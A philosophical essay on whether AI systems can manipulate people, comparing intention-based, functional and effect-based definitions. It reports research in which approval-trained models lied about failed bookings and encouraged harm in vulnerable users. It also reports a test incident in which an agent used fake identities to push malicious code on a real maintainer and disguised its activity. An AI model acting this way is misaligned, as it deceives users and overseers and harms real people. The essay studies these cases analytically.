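Baron seems right about most individual advertisements, because somebody at an agency chose the photograph and wanted people to buy the product. But her reply is less convincing for markets. Suppose hundreds of credit card companies design their bills differently. Those that happen to print the minimum payment in bold earn more, because their customers pay off less each month and owe more interest. Other companies copy the layout of whichever company is doing well, without knowing why. Eventually, every bill has the minimum payment in bold and millions of people are deeper in debt, though nobody wanted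 them to pay less.

Wood could say that the market manipulates these people. Baron could say that the companies manipulate them if the companies were reckless, but she would also have to show that they aimed to influence customers. They may have wanted only to be as profitable as their rivals. The shop's software arrived at its cancellation page in much the same way, but in weeks rather than years.

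One of Klenk's examples also seems to lack a manipulator, though he doesn't use it to make this point. Taylor needs a cheap place to live and ends up in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his room. Klenk treats this as a paradigm of manipulation by peer pressure, but he doesn't mention anyone who wants Taylor to drink. If Taylor's housemates wouldn't care whether he drank, perhaps he is under pressure but nobody is manipulating him. Or perhaps the fraternity's culture is manipulating him, which is the kind of manipulation Wood has in mind.

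### Where a company's intention could be

When a company influences people, the intention could belong to the company, an employee, or the software. Graff finds problems with all three. He thinks attributing intentions to algorithms is too controversial for critics of online influence to rely on. Many philosophers who write about group intentions, including Michael Bratman and John Searle, explain them in terms of the intentions of individuals, so the company couldn't have an intention unless its members had suitable ones.

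We could instead attribute an intention to a company whenever this helps to explain or predict its decisions. Graff objects that companies carefully control what they say and do in public, so outsiders have poor evidence about what a company is trying to do. The evidence they do have tends to be too vague. The philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argue that Google has a manipulative intention because it has advised app makers to consider several ways of earning money to maximise revenue. But as Graff says, Google didn't specify in this advice what kind of influence anyone should use.

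It may also be impossible to find any individual with a suitable intention. Graff quotes Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who point out that a harm can be foreseeable for a group when no single member could reasonably have foreseen it. At the shop, for example, one team might set the target for renewals, another might buy the software and a third might restrict telephone hours to save money. Anyone who knew about all three decisions could have predicted that customers would have trouble cancelling, but perhaps nobody knew about all three.

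These problems are most serious for accounts that require the manipulator to intend the means or the fault. A renewal target is an aim to change what customers do, and companies often write such targets down. If Baron is right that an aim and recklessness are enough, investigators could look for the target and any warnings the company ignored, and wouldn't need an email proposing to exhaust customers. But someone still has to have been reckless, and when each team knows only part of what happened, recklessness may be as hard to find as an intention.

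### Who owes concern?

Most philosophers think manipulation requires more than an intention. In Cardiff University's summary of the usual view, manipulators also show too little concern for the target as an agent. Baron explains this by treating manipulativeness as the vice of trying to steer others too much or in the wrong ways. She calls the opposite vice isolationism, and an isolationist might not even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. According to Graff, Baron thinks manipulativeness is bad because manipulative people don't see others as rational beings who can make their own decisions.

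This could rule out manipulation by machines even if they have intentions. To show *insufficient* concern is to show less than one ought to, and it isn't clear that software ought to show any. A landslide has no concern for the village it destroys, but we wouldn't accuse it of showing too little. If only beings with moral obligations can show insufficient concern, and the assistant has no such obligations, then it can't manipulate users in this sense, even if it wants to keep them talking.

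Toddlers are a problem for this argument. A two-year-old hardly has a duty to respect her father's capacity for deliberation, so if she can manipulate him, someone can manipulate without owing anyone concern. A defender could say that her crying is only a precursor to manipulation, or that we hold children to adult standards because that is how they learn them. Neither reply seems obviously right, and both conflict with how parents talk.

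"Insufficient" could also refer to what the target is due rather than what the influencer owes. A smoke alarm has no duty to detect smoke, but it can be insufficiently sensitive because the people it protects need a better one. Similarly, the assistant could be insufficiently responsive to whether the lonely user has good reason to stay up, judged by what we would expect of a decent person in its place. This reading makes sense for machines, but it changes Baron's view considerably, because she was describing a flaw in someone's character and a smoke alarm has no character.

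### Answers for machines

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers an algorithm that works much like the shop's software. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. The entry lists several things we could say about such an algorithm:

- Manipulation doesn't require an intention or any other state of mind, so the algorithm can manipulate.
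- Manipulation requires an intention, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate.
- Manipulation in the full sense requires an intention, but the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or has what Sven Nyholm calls a "manipulation-like" influence.
- Manipulation is influence that shows no concern for how it works, as Klenk holds, so the algorithm manipulates if it operates without such concern.
- The algorithm manipulates if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent this.

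According to the entry, many people will dislike both of the first two answers. Dropping the intention requirement without replacing it would make it hard to explain why Brandon didn't manipulate Alice, so those who drop it usually replace it with something else. Denying that machines manipulate is easier to accept than it may sound, because customers could still complain that the shop treated them badly. Graff, for instance, takes no position on whether to call harmful online influence manipulation, but argues that it can be wrong because of its effect on people's autonomy.

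Appealing to a looser sense of "manipulation" helps only if we know how loose it is. A traffic jam also wears people down until they give up, but nobody thinks it manipulates them, even in a loose sense. The entry cites Jessica Pepp and colleagues as giving this answer, but in their post for Cardiff University they write that algorithms "really can manipulate people", which sounds more like rejecting the requirement of intention.

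The answer about careless designers still depends on a human's state of mind, but it requires only carelessness rather than intention. It would probably cover the negligent manager, if we extend it from designers to deployers, and it would cover the company behind the assistant if the company should have tested how it treats lonely people. However, suppose two companies release assistants that send lonely users exactly the same messages. One company tested its assistant thoroughly and was unlucky, while the other didn't bother to test. On this answer, only the second company's assistant manipulates anyone. That is a sensible way to decide which company to blame, but it is strange to tell the first company's users that they weren't manipulated when they received the same messages.

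If manipulation depends on what people at a company have in mind, the company can also start manipulating customers without changing anything it shows them. Suppose the shop's manager looks at the cancellation page, sees how exhausting it is, and keeps it because renewals are up. He now has the intentions that Baron and Hanna require, so he is now manipulating his customers, although the page is the same and customers wouldn't notice any difference. Someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention can accept this, since a landlord who learns about a loose roof tile and leaves it there also starts doing something worse. Someone who rejects the requirement will say that the manager has only discovered manipulation that was already going on.

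## Whether an AI system can have the intention itself

The argument that AI systems never manipulate anyone also needs its second premise, that AI systems don't have intentions. This premise seems plausible for the program that assembles the shop's cancellation page, but less so for a chatbot that can write out a plan and then follow it. On a common view, people who act intentionally want a result and believe their actions will bring it about. Philosophers who ask whether AI systems have intentions therefore often start by asking whether these systems have beliefs and desires.

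### Beliefs and desires in language models

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that these mental states follow. For example, something that answers a question must know things, and something that knows things has beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) approaches the question through interpretationism, the view that a system has whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. If we can predict a chatbot much better by supposing that it wants to be helpful, an interpretationist will see little point in asking whether it really wants to.

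Sceptics can reply that behaviour is unusually weak evidence of intention in a language model. When a friend says "I missed you", that is good evidence that they did. A language model learned to write from people who missed each other, so it could produce the same sentence without wanting anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. Klenk adds that a system that can plan and use tools looks goal-directed but doesn't necessarily have the mental states of a human agent.

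The comparison with role play seems to weaken what chatbots write about themselves, as evidence of intention, more than it weakens what they do. An actor who says Iago's lines doesn't want to ruin anybody. But if an actor playing a pickpocket went home with the audience's wallets, people would conclude that the actor himself wanted them.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also points out that even if everyone agreed that AI systems have some mental states, it would be hard to tell which ones. We understand other people through instinct, introspection and thousands of years of shared experience, none of which developed for understanding machines. Tarsney thinks researchers are making progress in finding out what a model believes, but that desires and intentions look much harder to identify. He also thinks the dispute is largely between rival theories of what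 mental states are. Two people could therefore agree on everything the flattering assistant does and everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether it wants the lonely user to stay.

One way around this problem is to use simplified notions of belief and desire, as Tom-Felix Berger does in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Another is to ask only whether a system has *functional intention*, which we ascribe based on how its behaviour depends on outcomes, without claiming that it has an inner life.

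### When changing someone becomes a means

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation by AI can differ:

- **Incentives:** would influencing people improve the system's score in training?
- **Intent:** can we understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective?
- **Covertness:** how far are people unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them?
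- **Harm:** does the influence leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been?

Researchers can make incentives precise by drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In a diagram of a system that recommends one video a day, today's recommendation and the user's current taste each have an arrow to today's click, because both affect whether she clicks. Today's recommendation also has an arrow to tomorrow's taste, because what people watch affects what they like. Tomorrow's taste has an arrow to tomorrow's click, and the pattern repeats each day.

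Whether the system has an incentive to change her taste depends on which clicks its score counts. If the score counts only today's click, no arrow in the diagram leads from tomorrow's taste to the score. If the score counts every click over ten days, a path leads from today's recommendation through tomorrow's taste to the later clicks and the score. The system then has what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, which means that changing her taste can be a way of scoring better.

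For example, suppose a system recommends one video a day to a user who clicks on gardening videos 50% of the time and angry political videos 40% of the time. Suppose also that after a single recommendation of an angry video, her taste changes, and from the next day she clicks on angry videos 80% of the time. A system that counts only today's click will recommend gardening. Over ten days, however, gardening videos would get an average of 5 clicks, while angry videos would get 7.6 (0.4 on the first day and 7.2 over the other nine). If her taste couldn't change, ten days of angry videos would average only 4 clicks.

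Developers could remove this incentive by counting only immediate clicks, or hide it by having the system plan as though its recommendations never affected anyone's taste. But either change can make a system less useful, and some systems ought to change people. For example, software that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it aims to change what pupils believe about maths.

### Acting as if there were an incentive

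A system can have an incentive to influence people without acting on it, perhaps because its training ended before it learned effective tactics. It could also influence people without an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a hypothetical untrained system whose randomly chosen parameters happen to make it reason about people's beliefs and covertly change them. This system has no incentive to do so because it has no objective that its behavior could advance.

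To cover such cases, an early version of the paper proposed that a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human", intentionally and covertly. This definition doesn't require harm, so a covert nudge towards a healthier diet could count. The version published in October 2023 kept the four dimensions but dropped the definition and noted that the field hadn't agreed on one.

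Without a restriction, any system can be said to act "as if" it were pursuing an objective, because we can always invent one that awards a point for exactly what the system does and none for anything else. The early version suggests considering only objectives that are much simpler to describe than the behaviour itself. Its example is a recommender that looks up each recommendation in a long, fixed list. If the list covertly influences all sorts of people in ways that keep them watching, "keep people watching" is a short description of what it does, and the recommender counts as manipulative. If the list influences one person on one occasion and is otherwise random, no short description fits, so the recommender probably doesn't count as manipulative.

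Tarsney objects that a system may push people in a consistent direction even if its behaviour as a whole doesn't fit any coherent set of incentives. Suppose the assistant makes lonely users feel guilty about leaving, but also recommends evening classes, loses track of the topic and sometimes ends conversations for no reason. No simple goal explains all of this, but its users might become more isolated. Tarsney concludes that "as if" definitions face most of the same difficulties as attributing real intentions.

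This is a good objection to looking for one goal behind everything a system does, but a weaker one to asking only whether one kind of reply depends on one kind of effect. People aren't perfectly coherent either, and we can tell what Joan's presents are for without understanding her whole personality.

### Would it do the same if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for a single outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed to follow from it too. Bob, for example, burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still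 start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. (Ward and colleagues had used a version of this idea in their 2023 definition of deception.)

The recommender in the example above passes the test. Suppose the user's taste were going to change overnight whatever the recommender showed her. It could then average 7.7 clicks instead of 7.6 by recommending gardening on the first day and angry videos afterwards. It would no longer have a reason to start with an angry video, so its purpose in starting with one was to change her taste.

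People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, as when someone gives to charity to help others, impress friends and pay less tax. The full definition therefore lets us guarantee several outcomes at once, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative as good. This excludes the newsletter that the charity also sends the donor. The definition also applies to each situation separately. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender gets watch time but did not intend to, because nothing it could have shown her would have made a difference.

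To use this version of the test, we need to know what the agent believes and what it is trying to maximise. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions give the same result if the agent always does what is best for it, however its circumstances change, and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

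In a behavioural test of intention, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was instructed to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it agreed that a banana was a good choice and stopped hinting. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. GPT-4 therefore intended, in the functional sense, to make the user say "banana" and not just name a fruit.

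### Testing the flattering assistant

Whether the assistant intends to make the lonely user feel guilty depends on why she approves of its replies. Suppose for now that it chooses whichever reply is most likely to win her approval, and that she presses thumbs-up 70% of the time when it sounds hurt and 40% of the time when it wishes her good night. She might approve of the hurt replies more often because she feels guilty, or because they seem affectionate.

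| | She approves out of guilt | She approves because it seems affectionate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sounds hurt | 70% | 70% |
| It simply says "good night" | 40% | 40% |
| It simply says "good night", but she feels just as guilty anyway | 70% | 40% |
| Does it intend her guilt? | Yes | No |

In the first column, the assistant no longer needs to sound hurt once her guilt is guaranteed, so her guilt was a means to her approval. In the second, her guilt is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. If she presses the button before deciding whether to go to bed, her lost sleep is a side effect in both columns. The assistant says the same words in both, so we couldn't tell what it intends from the words alone.

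However, the assistant may not be choosing its replies to win approval, even though training rewarded it for approval. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The agent had been rewarded for getting coins, but it did not intend to get the coin.

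Similarly, the assistant may have learned only to sound hurt whenever a lonely person says "good night". To find out, testers could have the user say that she already feels terrible about leaving, or has already given the conversation a thumbs-up. If the assistant then stopped sounding hurt, this would be some evidence of a functional intention. If it carried on, its behaviour would seem more like habit.

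But such tests can mislead, because telling a system that an outcome is guaranteed may change its behavior for other reasons. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, it did so, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive in English made GPT-4 notice what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a lonely user who says she feels terrible might get a kinder reply simply because she sounds upset.

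Even if the assistant fails the test, the larger process that produced it may pass. If lonely users started to approve of a plain "good night", the next round of training would make hurt replies less common. The shop's software also passes, because the exhausting cancellation page would lose its advantage if customers renewed whatever the page looked like. The market in which credit card companies copied each other's bills arguably passes too, and so does a thermostat, because it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway.

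Critics could say that this lets too many systems count as having functional intention for the concept to matter. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, but say that it becomes more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. We might therefore treat functional intention as a matter of degree. A good chatbot would have more of it than a thermostat, because the chatbot can adjust to many obstacles that nobody planned for, while the thermostat adjusts to one kind of change in one way.

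The test also leaves out several things that people usually associate with intention, such as whether the system is aware of what it is doing and whether it would recognise that as manipulation. It also excludes side effects that the agent foresees and accepts. Some lawyers would say that a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money intends, at least indirectly, to kill the passengers, but under this test the person intends only to destroy the plane and get the money. This matters for the lonely user because an assistant that knew its replies were making her lose sleep, and carried on anyway, would seem worse than one that didn't know.

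### Training on users' approval

Williams and Carroll's experiment gives some evidence about which of these descriptions fits real language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used about 128,000 opening situations. Simulated users asked for help with bookings, advice about risky choices, opinions on politics or something like therapy.

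Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the model tried to buy a ticket but got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when it told them the booking had failed. The trained model often claimed that the booking had worked, asked for more details as though there had been no error, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

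The therapy conversations come closest to the lonely user's case. The researchers described some simulated users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. The model learned to encourage things like drug use only in the vulnerable users. In one demonstration, it treated two users differently although their descriptions differed almost only in character. Its behaviour therefore depended on a feature that predicted whether harmful encouragement would win approval. This rules out chance but not habit, because the model could have learned to encourage people who sound dependent without representing their approval at all.

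Attempts to correct the behaviour are more revealing. The researchers had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from learning to lie about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Because the researchers trained a new model each time, this shows that the *training process* produced whatever tactics could still win approval. It doesn't show that either model would have changed its own tactics if someone had blocked them.

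Mixing in standard safety examples also didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when these made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the manipulative model scored no differently from the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and Carroll also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often seemed willing to deceive users for their own supposed good. It rarely stated a harmful motive without such a justification. If this reasoning reflected how the model actually chose its replies, it would be evidence of something like an intention to manipulate. But other research has found that written reasoning can misrepresent the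 process that produces the answer, and Williams and Carroll draw no firm conclusion. They call the behavior "motivated reasoning" because the model seemed to find a justification for whatever training had rewarded.

The kindly justifications don't show that the model lacked a manipulative aim either. Joan, who gives her relatives presents that make them feel guilty, would also say she was being generous.

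The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their larger claim rests on more than one small model, since they found similar effects in another family, Google's Gemma 2, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. At about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a milder effect with real people. Training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

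### The fake accounts

In a more recent case, a capable system manipulated, or tried to manipulate, a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

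Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The testers hadn't told it not to, either. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But the error doesn't fully explain what happened, because in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

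This is better evidence of functional intention than Williams and Carroll's experiment, because the agent adapted within a single run. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The fake identities were obviously useful for getting the code approved. A direct test would be to restart the run with the code already approved and see whether the agent still invents people to argue for it, though it probably wouldn't.

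*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The attack therefore wasn't a fluke, though the high rate could come from a strong habit rather than an intention. AISI found that the model often carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It frequently acknowledged that this could do harm.

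Mythos 5 also frequently reasoned that the real targets were simulated, which makes its intention harder to describe. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the man he hit, because he didn't know who it was. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, perhaps it intended only to get past a fictional character.

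But Louis had no warning, whereas Mythos 5 was told repeatedly in the later tests that its targets were real. A person who kept deciding it was all pretend would be reckless at best. The model's belief, if it had one, may also have been a convenient product of its reasoning, like the kindly motives in Williams and Carroll's experiment. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

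The incident makes it hard to deny that some AI systems have functional intentions to influence people. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 cared whether the maintainer gave in, or had any experience of wanting him to. Iago presumably cared whether his manipulation worked and experienced wanting it to. The incident also doesn't show that the model thought of its actions as manipulation, though none of the accounts of human manipulation discussed above requires a manipulator to think this.

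How this affects the short argument depends on what kind of intention manipulation requires. If it requires only an aim that explains the behaviour, even one the manipulator is unaware of, then a functional intention as flexible as Mythos 5's seems to be enough, and the second premise is false. Someone could reply that even Joan's hidden aim belongs to a creature that can want things. The second premise would then depend on the unresolved dispute about beliefs and desires, and no one could use the argument for reassurance until that dispute was settled.

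Accepting that AI systems can have functional intentions wouldn't settle the case of the flattering assistant. One assistant might sound hurt because this makes lonely users feel guilty, and would stop if they felt guilty without it. Another might sound hurt purely out of habit. Only the first would intend to make users feel guilty, but users of both could receive exactly the same messages and lose the same amount of sleep.

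## Definitions that do without intention

If two assistants send lonely users the same messages and cause them to lose the same amount of sleep, it seems that either both manipulate their users or neither does. The simplest way to get this result is to define manipulation by its effect alone. Under this definition, anything manipulates people if it tends to make their beliefs, feelings or desires fall short of some ideal, for instance by bypassing their reasoning.

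If manipulation is defined only by its effects, too many things count as manipulators. Suppose a superstitious woman thinks that stepping on a crack in the pavement brings bad luck. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and steps into the road to avoid it. The mud has caused a false belief and a groundless fear, and has changed what she does. By that definition, the mud has manipulated her, which is absurd.

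People can have the same kind of effect by accident. In their post for Cardiff University, the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very much like his ex-partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's face has affected Daniel without engaging his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

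### When the effect explains the behaviour

Pepp and colleagues, who developed their view in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), keep the effect and add an *explanatory condition*. On their definition, a feature or behaviour is manipulation only if both of these are true:

1. It tends to influence people's behaviour in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. This tendency is part of the reason why the feature or behaviour is there.

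The effect of an influence can help explain why it occurs, even if nobody intended that effect. The Instagram algorithm shows people extremist propaganda partly because propaganda gets them to watch more than they would rationally choose to, though the engineer never wanted this. In contrast, the mud that fell off somebody's boot would be there even if everyone walked straight over it, and the stranger's looks don't depend on how Daniel reacts to them.

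The same streak of mud could meet the condition if it had a different history. Suppose a council trains a cleaning robot and scores it on how little dirt shoppers carry into a market hall. The robot ends up leaving streaks of mud near the door, because superstitious shoppers who see the mud turn back and so bring in no dirt. It no longer seems absurd to say that these shoppers are being manipulated, though we would say the robot is manipulating them, not the mud.

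The explanatory condition concerns the history of a behavior. If training kept an assistant's hurt-sounding replies because guilty users approved of them, the assistant manipulates, whether it sounds hurt in order to make users feel guilty or out of habit. We also have to explain only one kind of reply, rather than find one simple goal that fits everything a system does, as the "as if" definition required.

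Relying on history has an odd result, though. When the shop's software first tries the exhausting cancellation page on a few customers, the page is there only because the software happened to put those pieces together. Once the software adopts the page, it is there because it keeps customers from leaving. So the page manipulates later customers but not the first few, who had the same trouble cancelling. One could reply that the software was running tests to find out what would move people, but the page's own tendency to keep customers from leaving still doesn't explain why the first few saw it.

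The condition may also be too broad. Suppose breeders have long favoured puppies whose faces buyers find hardest to resist. These faces tend to make people take home dogs they can't look after, and this is part of why the puppies have them. Pepp and colleagues could say the breeding process, rather than the puppy, manipulates the buyers. But they say the manipulator in the Instagram case is the algorithm, not the training that produced it, and it isn't obvious why the puppy should be different.

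### The indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also drops the requirement of intention, but he defines manipulation by what is missing from the explanation. On his *indifference view*, manipulation has two parts:

1. The influence has the purpose of affecting someone.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to that person doesn't explain the choice of means.

An influence reveals reasons, in this sense, if it makes people more likely to do, think or feel what they have reason to, and to do so because they recognise those reasons.

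The mud and the stranger don't manipulate because they don't have the purpose of affecting anyone. But Klenk understands purpose as function, so an influence can have a purpose that nobody intended. A page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers in, and that function explains the design even if no person or company meant it to work that way. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos regardless of whether they give viewers any reason to watch them.

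He used to call manipulation "careless" influence, but this suggested that manipulators are lazy. Iago plans with great care but is indifferent to whether Othello has good reasons for what he comes to believe. This indifference is close to Baron's recklessness, except that on the functional reading it is only the absence of a certain kind of explanation, not a state of mind.

"Indifference" can seem too mild a word. Klenk points out that hardly any fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving, and that the one who texts parents just wants the money. But this fraudster also needs the mother to miss the reasons she has, because she would keep her money if she saw them. The definition still covers him, because it requires only that he didn't choose the message in order to reveal reasons.

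In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns the idea into a test by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. The politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment fails the test because she would have kept any method that won votes. The campaign's chatbot also fails it, even in the fair version of the voter's story.

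He notices a gap in the test. Suppose the only way to influence Mr Spock, the supremely logical *Star Trek* character, is to send him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so nobody could fail the test with him, yet it seems someone could still manipulate him. Klenk adds a second condition, that whatever method the influencer had chosen would have revealed reasons. But someone who can send only proofs meets that condition too. His later wording works better, since we can say the sender chose a proof because nothing else would move Spock.

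It is also unclear how large a part revealing reasons must play in an influencer's motives. Klenk doesn't want to count a marketer as manipulative if she puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. He says she needn't care what passers-by want out of life, so long as she cares how she influences them. But he also writes that manipulators aren't *ultimately* motivated by revealing reasons. The marketer presumably put up the poster to sell the medicine, so by that standard she is a manipulator, as is nearly everyone who sells anything.

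It seems better to treat revealing reasons as a limit on how the marketer sells. She isn't indifferent if she would have scrapped the poster on learning that the benefits weren't real, even though it would have sold just as well. A company could build a similar limit into its software, for example by having it reject any design that works only on customers who misunderstand it.

### Comfort, music and a smart suit

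On the indifference view, a friend who puts her arm round a man crying at a funeral seems to be manipulating him. She wants him to feel better and does what usually works, probably without thinking about reasons.

Klenk can reply that an influence can reveal reasons through feeling as well as argument. The friend's arm shows the man that he isn't alone, which is a real reason to feel less desperate. This seems right, and it may explain why the assistant's "I missed you" is different. The sentence comforts the lonely user in much the same way, but if nobody has missed her, it reveals no such reason.

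Music is harder to fit into Klenk's definition. When a band plays something fast to get people dancing, the song mostly makes dancing fun rather than revealing how much fun it would be. A lullaby doesn't show a baby why she ought to sleep. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate, and that this can be perfectly all right, so he could say the same about musicians. His definition leaves open when manipulation is wrong. But the more kinds of innocent influence the word covers, the less a company learns from hearing that its product manipulates people.

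The job applicant in a smart suit is an even more awkward case, because Klenk himself uses it against the definition of manipulation as anything between persuasion and coercion. A suit may reveal a reason to hire someone, since it shows they take the job seriously. But most applicants would wear one even if it showed nothing, as long as interviewers liked it. By the test the politician failed, these applicants are manipulating the interviewers.

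The suit is also a problem for the explanatory condition. The applicant wore it because of its effect on interviewers, so whether this is manipulation depends entirely on whether making a good impression counts as bypassing their reason. Pepp and colleagues can say it doesn't, but then they need an account of bypassing, and none of the usual ones works very well.

### What is a chatbot's sentence for?

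To apply the indifference view to a chatbot, we have to decide what its sentences are for. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that her train leaves at six. One answer is that this sentence only serves to continue the text in a likely way, since that is what language models first learn to do. If so, a chatbot is indifferent to reasons in everything it writes. Klenk compares such systems to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, people who don't care whether what they say is true.

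He sees the danger that, if all generative AI turned out to be manipulative, the concept wouldn't help tell good uses from bad ones. But a system that only continued text wouldn't have the purpose of affecting anyone, so strictly speaking nothing it wrote would be manipulation, and that blanket verdict wouldn't be much use either.

Developers also train chatbots on people's approval, which does give the replies a purpose of affecting people. We can then ask why training kept each *kind* of reply. On a common view of function, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why animals have hearts. Suppose a chatbot's raters can look up train times, and they approve of 90% of the correct times it gives but only 20% of the wrong ones. Training then favours correct times because they are correct, and it seems fair to say their function is to tell passengers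 when to be at the station.

Suppose the same raters can't check answers to medical questions, and approve 80% of confident answers whether they are right or wrong. Training will keep these answers because they are confident, even if many are also true. On this reading, the chatbot reveals reasons to people who ask about trains but is indifferent towards people who ask about their health, even if both get correct answers.

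This seems the most sensible way to apply the view, but it requires knowing a good deal about how a developer trained the system and what the raters could check. Pepp and colleagues require a bad kind of influence to be part of the explanation, whereas Klenk requires a good kind to be missing. A confident medical guess needn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so only the indifference view counts it as manipulation, though most people would probably just call it unreliable.

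Klenk suggests a more practical test, comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A mismatch would be a sign of indifference. The test would flag the assistant that sells warranties by describing a flooded kitchen, because an adviser who wanted to reveal reasons would have given only the repair figures. It would miss the campaign's chatbot if a fair-minded adviser would have picked the same forty facts.

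### What happened to Othello

We could also start from the target and ask what it is to *be* manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, like Ava, the android in *Ex Machina* who pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Othello's beliefs would be flawed in the same way if a cyborg had planted them. So it seems we can tell whether someone was manipulated without knowing what the manipulator is capable of.

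He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago wrongs Othello, and this wrong explains the murder. If a bad dream had given Othello the same belief, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. The superstitious walker hasn't suffered an injustice either, so the proposal doesn't count the mud as a manipulator.

However, injustice can explain what people do without manipulating them. One of Klenk's own examples of how technology affects people is road underpasses that were deliberately built low, which kept some groups of people from reaching places they wanted to visit. Someone who stays at home because she can't get to the beach has a serious complaint, but it isn't that she was manipulated. Klenk says that the injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way, but the main difficulty is specifying which way that is. The proposal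 also has the same drawback as defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because we would have to show that the assistant treats lonely users unjustly before we could say that they were manipulated.

### Comparing people with their informed selves

Tarsney sets aside where an influence came from and looks at where it leads people. He compares what people believe or do after reading a statement with what they would endorse in *semi-ideal conditions*, which means that they have been presented with all the publicly available information that is relevant and have had enough time to think about it. He then defines two terms:

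- A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move its readers' beliefs further away from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- A statement is *manipulative* about a choice if it tends to move their behaviour further away from what they would endorse in those conditions.

The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because people in them may still reason badly or misunderstand what they have read. This is deliberate, because researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude, whereas nobody knows what a perfectly rational version of someone would think.

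Tarsney also wants to keep the opinions of developers and regulators out of the definition. If manipulation meant leading people away from what is good for them, developers or regulators would have to decide what that is. A chatbot that exaggerated the short-term benefits of exercise could then count as harmless, because exercise is good for people.

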